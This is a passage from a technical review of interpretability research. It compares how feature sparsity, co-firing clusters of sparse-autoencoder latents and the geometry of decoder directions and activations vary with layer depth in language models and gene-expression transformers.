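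Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to estimate that number directly. They used sparse coding, which learns a dictionary as an autoencoder does but has no encoder. Instead, an optimisation procedure finds the coefficients for each activation. With $n$ activations in a matrix $X$, the dictionary in $\Phi$ and the coefficients in $\alpha$, the loss is

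$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\|X - \Phi\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\alpha\|_1\right) .$$

Their measure, the normalised loss, divides this by $\lambda$ and by the average size of the largest coefficient on an input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\lambda\,\|\alpha\|_\infty} .$$

If the reconstruction is perfect, only the second term of the loss remains, and the normalised loss is the average sum of the coefficients divided by the average largest coefficient. For inputs with coefficients of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the normalised loss is 8/4, or 2. This is lower than the number of active features, four, because the weaker ones count for less. An imperfect reconstruction raises the value.

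To test the measure, Deng and colleagues made artificial activations from 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions. Each active feature had a random strength between 0 and 1, so the correct value was half the number of active features. The normalised loss was close to correct up to a value of about 20 and levelled off above that, so it cannot distinguish a dense layer from a very dense one. The plain count of non-zero coefficients did worse: it overestimated the true number and did not reliably distinguish sparse data from heavy-tailed random data with no sparse structure. L0 is also a count of non-zero values, but it comes from a trained encoder, so the result may not carry over exactly.

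They then measured every layer of four small versions of BERT, a Google model, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. The embeddings were generally the sparsest. The activations became less sparse over the following layers, then sparser again near the end. The decompositions explained at least 98% of the variance at every layer of every model, so differences in reconstruction error probably don't explain the pattern.

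The experiment has other limits. The four models have two, four, four and eight layers, so the smallest has no real middle. Deng and colleagues also used the same $\lambda$ at every layer of a model, but the normalised loss is independent of the scale of the activations only if $\lambda$ grows in proportion to it. Differences in scale between layers could therefore have shifted the results. The sparsity at the start is also not very surprising, because a token has nearly the same embedding wherever it appears, while later layers must also represent its context.

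The larger problem is that BERT is an encoder. It reads the text on both sides of a word and learns to fill in hidden words, whereas the last layer of a generative model prepares a prediction of the next token. Deng and colleagues included generative models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and the small TinyStories models), but measured only their token embeddings. These were much sparser than random Gaussian vectors, but without measurements from later layers, we can't tell how sparsity changes with depth in these models.

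### What the public autoencoder sets add

Gemma Scope is the best public set for checking whether generative models show the same pattern, because it has several autoencoders with different L0s at each layer. Lieberum and colleagues plotted error against L0 for roughly evenly spaced layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at all three sites. They describe performance as consistent, with smooth variation through the models, and do not single out any depth as the worst. That description could fit a gradual difference between the ends and the middle, but not a sharp one.

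The autoencoders in Llama Scope average 50 active latents at every layer, so a higher error at one layer would show that 50 latents are less adequate there. Llama Scope evaluates all 256 autoencoders, but uses the results mainly to compare their types and widths. Its detailed curves are for layers 7, 15 and 23 of 32, one in each third of the model but none near the beginning or the end, where the BERT results would predict the greatest sparsity.

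He et al. also define explained variance differently, dividing the squared error by $\|x\|^2$ instead of by the variance around the average activation. If the average activation accounts for half of $\|x\|^2$, an autoencoder with an FVU of 20% has an explained variance of 90% on their definition, instead of 80%. A layer where all activations share a large common component would therefore score well even if the latents captured little of the variation between activations.

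The easiest site to reconstruct differs between Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. In Gemma Scope, residual-stream autoencoders add more language-model loss than those for attention or MLP outputs. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because each block contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in one block's output harms the model little. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope 2. In Llama Scope, the residual-stream autoencoders generally did best on every measure, including added loss. He and colleagues suspect that some features are spread over the outputs of several blocks, so each output holds only a fragment. A comparison across depth therefore has to use the same site in every layer.

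Added loss is also harder to compare across layers than FVU, because later layers can amplify or correct an error, and an error in an early layer passes through more of them.

Llama Scope has one sign that the last layer differs from the others. When He and colleagues applied their residual-stream autoencoders to the instruction-tuned version of Llama, neither L0 nor added loss rose much at any layer except the last. This result shows how well the autoencoders transfer between two versions of the model, but not whether the last layer is sparser.

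### Latents that fire much of the time

L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates. If latent $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, then

$$L_0 = \sum_i p_i .$$

A latent that fires on 30% of tokens adds as much to L0 as 300 latents that each fire on 0.1%, so two layers can have the same L0 even if one has a few dense latents and the other has many rare ones.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) counts dense latents, usually defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. It uses Gemma Scope's residual-stream autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each, and repeats the count with thresholds of 5%, 20% and 30%.

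In layers 0 to 4, the share of dense latents (those that fire on more than a set percentage of tokens) has brief spikes at the 5% and 10% thresholds but not at the higher ones. The share is stable at every threshold from layer 5 to layer 23, then rises in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues attribute the early spikes to variation in autoencoder training. That is plausible, because a latent that fires on about 10% of tokens can easily land just above or just below the 10% threshold. But the count used one autoencoder per layer, and only retraining at the same layer would show whether the spikes move.

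Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have such a partner. There can therefore be up to twice as many dense latents as dense directions in the model. Sun and colleagues found the same pairing in TopK autoencoders they trained on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

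What the dense latents respond to changes with depth:

| Kind | Where it appears | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence and paragraph position | Mostly before layer 10 | Distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph |
| Context position | All depths | Distance from the start of the text |
| Meaningful word | Early layers | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Context-binding | Middle layers | The topic under discussion, which differs between documents |
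| Nullspace | Mainly the end | Directions with little direct effect on next-token scores |
| Alphabet | Dense only in the last layer | The first letter of the next token |

One pair of context-binding latents at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one latent or the other while it continued a text, and had a second language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the eleven most responsive pairs, in layers 12 to 17, the judge could not decide in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same document, compared with 53 to 80% when they came from other documents. The latents may therefore mark whichever topic is current, although Sun and colleagues could not rule out a fixed meaning too abstract to recognise.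 If they do mark the current topic, one latent represents different features in different documents, so counting latents is a poor way to count features.

At layer 25, the final layer, nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues found that removing one pair of them made the model's predictions less spread out across possible tokens. The effect was much smaller when they held the scale of the final normalisation step fixed, so the pair seems to adjust the model's confidence through that step. Removing other nullspace latents had almost no such effect.

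Alphabet latents make up another 20% of the dense latents at layer 25. There are 21 alphabet latents, so the layer must have about 105 dense latents. Each dense latent fires on at least 10% of tokens, so all the dense latents together add more than 10 to the layer's L0.

Dense latents also cover different directions at different depths. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces spanned by the densest latents at each pair of layers. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, while the last few layers differ from both. Randomly chosen rare latents have almost no overlap between layers.

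Dense latents could still be an artefact of training. To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the model's layer 25 activations and trained a new TopK autoencoder on what was left. For comparison, they trained another after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of rarer latents. The first autoencoder learned far fewer dense latents than either the comparison or the original, with dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If the training procedure produced dense latents whatever the data, they should have reappeared in the first autoencoder.

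This is good evidence that something in the residual stream at layer 25 is active much of the time, but it does not show that each dense latent matches one feature. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some may be noisy mixtures of rare features, and that their categories cover less than half of the dense latents. The test covers only the last layer, so it does not explain the early spikes.

The number of dense latents also depends on how the autoencoder is trained. McDougall and colleagues penalized latents that fire often, and found that a strong penalty eliminated every latent that fired more than 10% of the time. A dense direction remains in the residual stream, so the autoencoder has to divide it among rarer latents or reconstruct it less well. Counts of dense latents from Gemma Scope 2 are therefore not comparable with those of Sun and colleagues.

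### Sparse ends and a denser middle?

The evidence best supports the view that fewer features are active at once in early layers. Results from BERT embeddings and early OPT neurons both suggest this, although the BERT result comes from small encoders and the OPT result concerns neurons rather than features. The dense latents in Gemma 2 2B do not add support, because the early layers do not consistently have fewer of them than the middle layers.

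Evidence that more features are active at once in the middle layers comes mainly from BERT. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of dense latents stays flat throughout the middle layers. The number of ordinary latents needed for a given accuracy could still rise and fall there, since counting dense latents wouldn't detect that change.

For generative models, the most doubtful part of the BERT pattern is that fewer features are active in the final layers. Gemma 2 2B gains dense latents in its last two layers, the opposite of what that pattern would suggest. The total number of active latents could still fall if the rarer latents decline by more than the dense ones add, but we can't tell from the dense-latent counts whether it does.

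Gemma Scope 2 would allow a fairly direct test. Its autoencoders have an L0 (average number of active latents) near 10 or near 100 at every layer of five models. Comparing the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at the same L0 across a model's layers would show where that number of latents explains the least variance.

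## Do features that fire together form clearer groups at some depths?

Researchers have found groups of latents that fire together in language models, but mostly at a single layer or a handful of layers. Of the two sweeps that cover every layer, one uses transformers trained on gene activity, and the other groups raw coordinates of the residual stream instead of latents. So it is still unclear whether the groups are clearer in the middle of a language model than at either end.

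### The lobes at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B

Li and colleagues use the word "lobe" for a group of latents that tend to fire in the same documents. In animal brains, neurons with related functions often sit close together, and they wanted to know whether latents in the same lobe also have similar decoder directions. All their lobe results come from one autoencoder at layer 12 of the 26-layer model, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41.

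Spectral clustering grouped the latents into lobes based on how often they fired in the same 256-token blocks. With two lobes, about half the latents were active on code and mathematics and the other half on English text. With three, the English half split into one lobe for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and another for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues named the lobes in a separate step. They ran 10,000 Pile documents through the model, noted which lobe had the largest share of its latents firing in each block, and tallied the results by document type. Some link between lobes and document types was almost certain, because the lobes already reflected which latents fire in the same documents. Latents that respond only to the current token could also produce a code lobe, since curly brackets are common in code and rare in parliamentary debates,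 so a code lobe doesn't require the abstract features one might expect in the middle of a model.

Two significance tests support the link between lobes and directions. In the comparison with shuffled labels, the adjusted mutual information was 954 standard deviations above chance. For the second test, Li and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction. They trained it on 80% of the latents and tested it on the rest, using balanced accuracy, which gives each lobe equal weight. The classifier scored 74 standard deviations above those trained on random directions.

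Both tests measure how well co-firing matches direction, not how sharply the co-firing groups separate. Suppose that at one layer, each latent fires in either code or English documents but never in both. At another layer, every latent fires in both, but slightly more often in one. Spectral clustering would return two lobes at each layer if set to find two. If the decoder directions reflected that difference, the classifier could do equally well at both layers. Repeating these tests at all 26 layers would therefore not show where the groups are clearest.

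Li and colleagues compare depths only for pairs of latents, not for lobes. For each latent at layer 0 and at layer 12, they found the latents with the most similar decoder directions and calculated the phi coefficient between them. At both layers, latents with more similar directions fired together more, but the relationship was weaker at layer 0. They didn't include a late layer in the comparison, so the relationship could peak in the middle or keep strengthening to the end.

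The difference may arise because many latents in early layers correspond to a single token, as Li and colleagues note. Two tokens can have similar directions because they are interchangeable, even if they rarely appear together. For instance, the British and American spellings of a word seldom occur in the same document. Single-token latents may also vary widely in frequency, as words do, which limits how high phi can go. Latents at layer 0 could therefore form clear co-firing groups even though direction and co-firing are only weakly linked there.

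The same researchers found that the overall arrangement of decoder directions differs in the middle layers, but they leave open whether this difference is related to the lobes.

### Small clusters at a few layers

Clarke and colleagues covered more layers: 0 and 8 in GPT-2 small, and 0, 12, 18 and 21 in Gemma 2 2B. They also defined co-firing much more strictly, requiring both latents to be active on the same token. They scored pairs by Jaccard similarity and raised the cut-off for an edge until the largest connected piece of the graph had no more than 200 latents. Most latents ended up with no edges, and the rest formed small clusters.

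The rates at which pairs of latents fired together varied more than they would if latents fired independently. Many pairs fired together less often than chance predicts, and a smaller number did so more often.

Clarke and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes at one layer of each model, including seven at layer 8 of GPT-2 small with between 768 and 49,152 latents, and found that clusters shrink in larger dictionaries. This complicates any comparison across depth, even one that uses the same number of latents at every layer. If the middle layers represent more features than the early ones, 16,000 latents will describe the middle layers more coarsely, and clusters there could be larger for that reason alone.

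L0 has a similar effect. In Gemma 2 2B, autoencoders with a lower L0 had smaller clusters on average. One cluster at layer 12 distinguishes phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". In the standard autoencoder for that layer, which has an L0 of about 80, phrases such as "most of" activate the "some of" and "all of" latents together, and their relative strengths vary with the quantity. An autoencoder with an L0 of 22 at the same layer produced a similar cluster with much more distinct categories. If the two autoencoders had come from different layers, a reader could easily have concluded that one layer of the model has sharper groups.

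The rule for cutting edges would also hide some real differences between layers, because the search sets a higher cut-off where latents co-activate more strongly. In an extreme case, Clarke and colleagues found that so many latents in Gemma 2 2B fired together on the token marking the start of a text that the cut-off became very high, and they had to exclude such special tokens from the counts. Connected pieces are also cruder groups than those Leiden finds, because a single strong edge can merge two otherwise separate clusters.

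The contents of the clusters seem to change with depth. At layer 0 of GPT-2 small, one cluster has a latent for each day of the week and an eighth latent, the hub, that fires alongside them when the token has no space in front of it. Other hubs at that layer distinguish British from American spellings, words ending in "-ist" from words ending in "-ism", and singular from plural words for a country's citizens. At layer 8, a cluster of five latents separates uses of "how", such as asking a question ("how did you meet?") and expressing degree ("how difficult this is"). Another cluster at layer 8 tracks a character's position in the last part of a web address.

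The layer 0 clusters concern the token itself, while those at layer 8 depend on the surrounding text. The "some of" cluster in Gemma 2 2B also depends partly on context, and a similar one appears at layer 18. But Clarke and colleagues chose these cases by looking for clusters they could interpret, so the examples don't show how many clusters of each kind a layer contains. Clusters about spelling in one layer could also be as well separated as clusters about meaning in another.

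### Every layer of two biology models

Kendiukhov counts modules at every layer of Geneformer, which has 18 layers, and scGPT, which has 12. In these models, the tokens are genes and the documents are single cells. Kendiukhov finds the modules by running the Leiden algorithm on each layer's PMI graph, calculated over about 4 million token positions. Dictionary size and L0 are the same at every layer of Geneformer, so neither can explain differences between its layers.

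| Geneformer layers | Modules at each layer | Average | Edges at each layer (thousands) | Variance explained by the autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 6, 8, 7, 8, 9, 12 | 8.3 | 446, 441, 404, 394, 393, 391 | 84–85% |
| 6–11 | 7, 8, 7, 7, 9, 8 | 7.7 | 383, 372, 369, 380, 388, 388 | 80–83% |
| 12–17 | 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 7 | 7.5 | 389, 384, 380, 340, 328, 343 | 77–81% |

The peak of 12 modules is at layer 5, the last layer in the first third of the model, so even if it is real, it doesn't support the idea that the middle is the most modular part. The peak may well not be real, since the next layer has seven modules and every other layer has between six and nine. Kendiukhov gives only one count per layer, so we can't tell whether another run of Leiden, or a newly trained autoencoder, would also produce 12. In scGPT, the same procedure produced five to seven modules at every layer, with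 no clear peak.

The number of edges changes more consistently. The average latent at layer 0 of Geneformer has edges to about 194 others, compared with about 145 at layer 16, though the number partly recovers between layers 9 and 12. Kendiukhov points out that the autoencoders' accuracy changes in a roughly similar way. Latents in later layers may really be less related to one another, or 32 latents may capture less of what those layers represent, so that the autoencoder misses some of the relationships.

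An edge can also represent a very weak association. The average latent fires on 0.7% of positions, or about 28,000 times, so two unrelated latents would coincide about 200 times by chance. If positions are independent, a pair needs to fire together only about 22% more often than that to pass Kendiukhov's significance test. The edge counts therefore measure how many pairs fire together more often than chance predicts, but not how strongly they are associated. They also cannot substitute for modularity, since sparser graphs tend to have a higher $Q$ anyway.

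The themes of the modules shift with depth, much as the themes of the clusters do in GPT-2 small. Layer 0 has six modules, including ones for cell division, metabolism and protein production. Layer 11 has eight, including some for broader processes, such as how cells specialise and respond to stress. Nearly all latents without a known biological meaning share a module with latents that have one. Kendiukhov cautions that this may be almost unavoidable when so few modules cover nearly every latent.

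Co-firing is also less closely linked to decoder direction in Geneformer than in Gemma 2 2B. Latents in the same Geneformer module had barely more similar decoder directions than latents in different modules, a gap of 0.075 standard deviations, whereas Li and colleagues found a clear link in Gemma 2 2B. The difference could come from the models, the data or the window, which was 256 tokens for Li and colleagues and a single token for Kendiukhov. Whatever the reason, lobes that match decoder directions may not be a general property of transformers.

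The biology results show that a transformer's module count can stay nearly flat across depth when dictionary size and L0 are fixed, but they are a poor guide to module counts in language models. The Geneformer counts come from 2,000 cells of a single cell line, and the modules reflect the processes in those cells. There is also no reason to think that layer 5 of Geneformer corresponds to any particular layer of a language model.

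### Communities of raw coordinates

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from earlier in its training. Each node in their graphs is one coordinate of the residual stream, which they call a unit, rather than a latent. Each edge is a correlation between two units' values. Since single coordinates carry no special meaning, groups of units may be largely unrelated to groups of latents.

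Fernando and Guitchounts took the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded the residual stream twice in each layer, before the attention block and before the MLP block. For each unit, they kept the 20 strongest correlations, positive or negative, as edges in a graph. They then divided the graph into communities with a version of the Leiden algorithm that tends to separate units joined by negative edges. This gave between 6 and 87 communities per layer across all the models and training stages. They do not give a count or a modularity score for each layer, so the range doesn't show which depths have more communities or clearer ones.

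The graph would have had edges by chance alone. With only 1,000 passages, a unit unrelated to all 4,095 others in Llama or OLMo would still have about 20 correlations of 0.09 or more.

Units, unlike latents, are the same at every layer, so one can directly compare the groupings at different layers. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the agreement between groupings fell smoothly as the layers got further apart, with no sharp boundaries. This is some evidence against the idea that a model has distinct early, middle and late stages of organisation. But one would expect the stream's correlations to change gradually anyway, because it carries most of its contents forward from one layer to the next.

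They also tested whether the communities relate to what each layer does. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that shows how much a small change in each input coordinate changes each output coordinate. In the trained models, the communities accounted for more of the Jacobian than random groups of the same sizes did, and their share rose over the layers. In an untrained OLMo with random weights, the communities also accounted for more than random groups did at all 32 layers, and by the study's measure this advantage was larger than in any trained model.

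Some of the community structure therefore comes from the architecture. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that studies of activation graphs also report results for an untrained model when feasible. Without that comparison, researchers may mistake structure that comes from the architecture for structure learned from the training data. A shuffled null model would not reveal this mistake, because shuffling destroys correlations from both sources. For latents, the equivalent check would be to train autoencoders on a model with random weights and see whether their co-activation graphs are already modular.

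Training did add a difference between units inside a community and units on the boundary between several. In the final version of OLMo, layers tended to amplify small changes in boundary units more than small changes in units inside a community. The difference was statistically significant at 24 of the 32 layers, compared with 14 earlier in training and none in the untrained model. In OLMo and Llama, it was concentrated in the middle and late layers. In Gemma 4 E4B, the final layers amplified changes in boundary units more, but many early and middle layers amplified them less.

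The effects are modest, with a median of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the final OLMo. They also depend on the algorithm used to find communities. Fernando and Guitchounts tried four on the final OLMo's graphs, and the share of layers with a significant positive effect ranged from 12.5% to 75%. They argue that the overall pattern is the same with all four, but claims about exactly which layers show the effect would be much less certain.

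### Is the middle more modular?

Two other studies group latents without using co-firing. One, *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal post, clusters the latents at each layer of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2B by decoder direction. The link between direction and co-firing was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12 in Gemma 2 2B, and almost absent in Geneformer, so clusters of directions are not a reliable substitute for co-firing groups.

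Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, studied 2,048 latents from layer 6 of GPT-2 small. For each latent, they built a graph of the tokens that appear near its strong activations, then clustered latents with similar graphs. Two latents can have similar graphs without ever firing together. They also sorted the latents into rough types by whether their tokens were mostly letters, digits or symbols. In the graph-based clusters, 76% of latents belonged to their cluster's most common type, compared with 85% when they clustered by token counts. Much of the grouping at a layer may therefore reflect which characters the latents respond to. The study does not compare layers.

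A direct test of whether the middle is more modular would measure the modularity of co-firing latents at every layer of a language model, with the same dictionary size and L0 throughout and a null model for each layer. None of the studies above does this:

| Study | Model | What it groups | Layers | Comparison with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Latents, by co-firing within 256 tokens | Layer 12 | Shuffled labels and random directions, to test the match with decoder directions |
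| Clarke and colleagues | GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B | Latents, by co-firing on one token | 2 of 12 and 4 of 26 | Expected co-occurrence for each pair |
| Kendiukhov | Geneformer and scGPT | Latents, by co-firing on one token | All | Permutation test for each edge, none for the modules |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B | Residual-stream coordinates, by correlation | All | Random groups of the same sizes, and an untrained OLMo |

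The claim that co-firing features form clearer groups in the middle layers of language models is therefore plausible but untested. The closest evidence is the comparison between layers 0 and 12 of Gemma 2 2B, but it measures something else and leaves out the late layers. Kendiukhov's sweep has the best-matched autoencoders, but its only peak is at one early layer in one of two gene models.

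## Does the overall arrangement of feature directions differ in the middle layers?

In Gemma 2 2B, the decoder directions spread out less evenly in the middle layers than near either end. Li and colleagues found this from the decoder weights alone, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of text or on a rule for when a latent is active. But it describes only the dictionary, and studies of the model's activations tend to find that they vary in more ways partway through a model.

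### The shape of the dictionary

If each decoder direction is a point, the dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 2B is a cloud of about 16,000 points in 2,304 dimensions, all at distance 1 from the origin. The covariance matrix describes the cloud's shape:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (w_i-\bar w)(w_i-\bar w)^{\top} ,$$

where $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, $\bar w$ is the average direction and $M$ is the number of latents. The eigenvectors of $C$ are the cloud's axes, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th axis, counting from the widest. In a perfectly round cloud all the eigenvalues are equal, while in a cigar-shaped one the first is much larger than the rest.

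Li and colleagues found that the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power law, $\lambda_k \approx \lambda_1 k^{-\alpha}$, which is a straight line of slope $-\alpha$ on a log-log plot. They fitted the slope to the 100 largest eigenvalues, because the smallest ones drop off abruptly for lack of data, and found it steepest in the middle layers. Each doubling of $k$ lowers the eigenvalue by 15% at a slope of −0.24 and by 28% at a slope of −0.47.

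The participation ratio converts a slope into an effective number of dimensions:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} .$$

For 100 eigenvalues, it is 100 if they are all equal and 1 if one axis has all the variance. The last two columns below are calculated from the published slopes, assuming an exact power law.

| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | Published slope | Largest eigenvalue divided by the hundredth | Effective dimensions out of 100 |
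|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | 3.0 | About 93 |
| 12 | −0.47 | 8.7 | About 70 |
| 24 | −0.25 | 3.2 | About 93 |

The cloud at layer 12 is clearly less even than those at layers 0 and 24, but it is far from flat, and none of the three is round. For the same number of points drawn from a round Gaussian cloud, random matrix theory predicts that the hundredth eigenvalue would be only about a tenth smaller than the largest.

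Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may act as a bottleneck, compressing information into fewer principal components. The slopes are weak evidence for this because they cover only the first 100 of 2,304 eigenvalues and don't show what share of the variance those 100 account for. If that share were smaller at layer 12, the cloud as a whole might be no narrower there. Li and colleagues also found that the eigenvalues of the activations decay much more slowly than those of the decoder directions, but a bottleneck in the model should narrow the activations too.

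Their second measure is the cloud's effective volume, the determinant of $C$, which is the product of the eigenvalues. They describe both the slope and the logarithm of the volume as peaking in intermediate layers, but the slope's "peak" is its most negative value, so it is unclear whether the volume is largest or smallest there. The volume depends on both how much variance the axes have and how evenly they share it. If the first 100 axes had the same total variance at layers 0 and 12, the steeper slope alone would make the volume at layer 12 about 9,000 times smaller, but about 10% more total variance at layer 12 would cancel that difference.

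### Is the middle more clustered?

Two clouds can have the same covariance even if one is smooth and the other is clumped. To measure clumping, Li and colleagues estimated the cloud's entropy $H$, which is lower when the points are more concentrated. They defined clustering entropy as $H_{\text{gauss}} - H$, where $H_{\text{gauss}}$ is the entropy of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, which is the highest entropy any cloud with that covariance can have. A higher value should mean more clustering, although other departures from a Gaussian shape would raise it too.

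Under this definition, their two descriptions of the result contradict each other. In the text, they describe the cloud as strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers, but in the plot's caption they describe the middle layers as having reduced clustering entropy, which would mean less clustering. Both statements appear in the preprint and in the later journal version.

The plot may show $H$ itself. Lower values in the middle layers would then be consistent with more clustering, but they could also come from the shape of the cloud, since a Gaussian cloud with a smaller volume has lower entropy.

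There is also an error in the printed formula for the Gaussian entropy. In $d$ dimensions, the standard formula is

$$H_{\text{gauss}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\log\left(2\pi e\,\lambda_k\right) .$$

The printed formula splits the Gaussian entropy into a constant and a sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, but leaves out the factor of ½ before the sum. The results are unaffected if this is only a misprint, but if the calculation followed the printed formula, every clustering entropy is wrong by half the logarithm of the volume. Because the decoder directions have length 1, the 100 eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so the printed formula would make the Gaussian entropy too low by at least 230 (in natural-log units). The error would also vary with the volume from layer to layer, so the plotted curve could partly reflect volume instead of clustering.

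$H$ is also hard to estimate. The method uses the distance from each point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and in 100 dimensions even 16,000 points are far apart. This biases the estimate, and the bias may depend on the shape of the cloud, which differs between layers. The 95% confidence intervals on the plot may not show this bias, but one could measure it by running the same method on Gaussian points with each layer's covariance. Until someone does that and resolves the contradiction, the clustering entropy is not good evidence that the middle layers are either more or less clustered.

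Li and colleagues also looked for smaller patterns, such as the parallelogram that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" would form if the step from "man" to "woman" matched the step from "king" to "queen". Their first search of the decoder directions found mostly noise. When they examined the model's activations on pairs of related words, they found that irrelevant properties, such as word length, obscured the pattern. After they removed these with a method that looks for projections separating known groups, pairs with the same relation formed tighter clusters. The groups were easier to separate at layer 12, but this result comes from activations on selected words and does not show how the decoder directions are arranged.

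### How many dimensions do the activations have?

Most layer-by-layer studies of raw activations measure intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a point's position within the data. For example, a wire bent through a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it extends in three directions.

A common estimator, TwoNN, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If $\mu$ is the second distance divided by the first and the points are locally uniform in $d$ dimensions, then

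$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d} .$$

A point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 41% farther away than its nearest in two dimensions, but only 3.5% farther in 20 dimensions. The estimator finds the dimension $d$ that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) used an extension of this method that can also compare more distant neighbours. It studied five language models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B. Each sample contained 10,000 activations, each taken at the last token of a different 20-token passage.

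The intrinsic dimension was in the tens at most, but it had a clear peak in all five models. In four of them, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, so it covered parts of both the early and middle thirds. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Every model had a second peak near the end, usually smaller than the first but equally high in OLMo.

The main peak seems to depend on what the model has learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low at every layer, and an untrained Pythia had no peak either. They also trained small classifiers on each layer's activations. Around the peak, the classifiers got worse at recovering sentence length but reached roughly their best accuracy at detecting swapped words and incoherent sentences. Models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better, but the evidence is weak because it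 comes from only five models.

More recent studies also find that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports this in several open models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduces the peak on 100-word Wikipedia passages and finds a second, later peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the highest TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension was about 19 to 22 in all six models tested, even though their activations ranged from 768 to 2,048 dimensions.

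That agreement may be partly due to the method. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with dimension, and the estimates tend to be too low when the true dimension is high. The position of the peak is therefore more reliable than its height.

The low-dimensional layers after the peak may also matter. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) measured the dimension of representations in transformers trained on proteins and images. In the protein models, the dimension peaked at 20 to 32 in the first third of the layers, then fell to 5 to 7 for most of the rest. In the image models, it fell only to about 22 before rising again. Abstract information, such as the category of an image, was clearest after the drop, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that comparable information about text emerged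 during the peak.

Cheng and colleagues think that differences in method may explain part of this disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sequence instead of taking the last token's, and they judged a layer's content by whether neighbouring points had the same label. The kind of data could matter too. A "high-dimensional middle" is a fair summary for language models tested on their last token, but the protein results show that it is not a general property of transformers.

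### Compressed dictionary, high-dimensional activations

The two findings are compatible because they concern different objects. The covariance of the dictionary gives each latent equal weight, regardless of how often it fires. The intrinsic dimension depends on which latents fire together and how freely their strengths vary.

A layer can have a more compressed dictionary than another layer and still have higher-dimensional activations. Suppose one layer has 100 latents with mutually perpendicular directions, but only one is active at a time. Its dictionary has about 100 effective dimensions, but its activations lie on 100 separate lines, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. At another layer, 100 latents all point within the same 10-dimensional subspace, and many are active at once with independent strengths. That layer's dictionary has at most 10 effective dimensions, and its activations have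 an intrinsic dimension of 10.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch of this general kind in a real model. At layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours and temperatures form other smooth shapes. The autoencoders divided each shape among many latents, each active on part of it, rather than representing it with a few latents that span its subspace.

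Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring how related those latents were, using the top three for each of three concepts (days, colours and temperatures). Similarity of decoder directions did not recover the three groups, but the probability of one latent firing given another did, as did a statistical model of their joint firing. The comparison covered only nine latents at one layer, and it doesn't rule out the much coarser link between co-firing lobes and directions in Gemma 2 2B. But it shows how a dictionary's geometry can differ from the geometry of the activations it describes.

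These results don't establish that both patterns occur in the same model, because the slopes come from Gemma 2 2B, which was not among the five models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Measuring both quantities at every layer of one model would show whether the dictionary is narrowest where the activations have the most dimensions.

### Do different models arrange their dictionaries alike?

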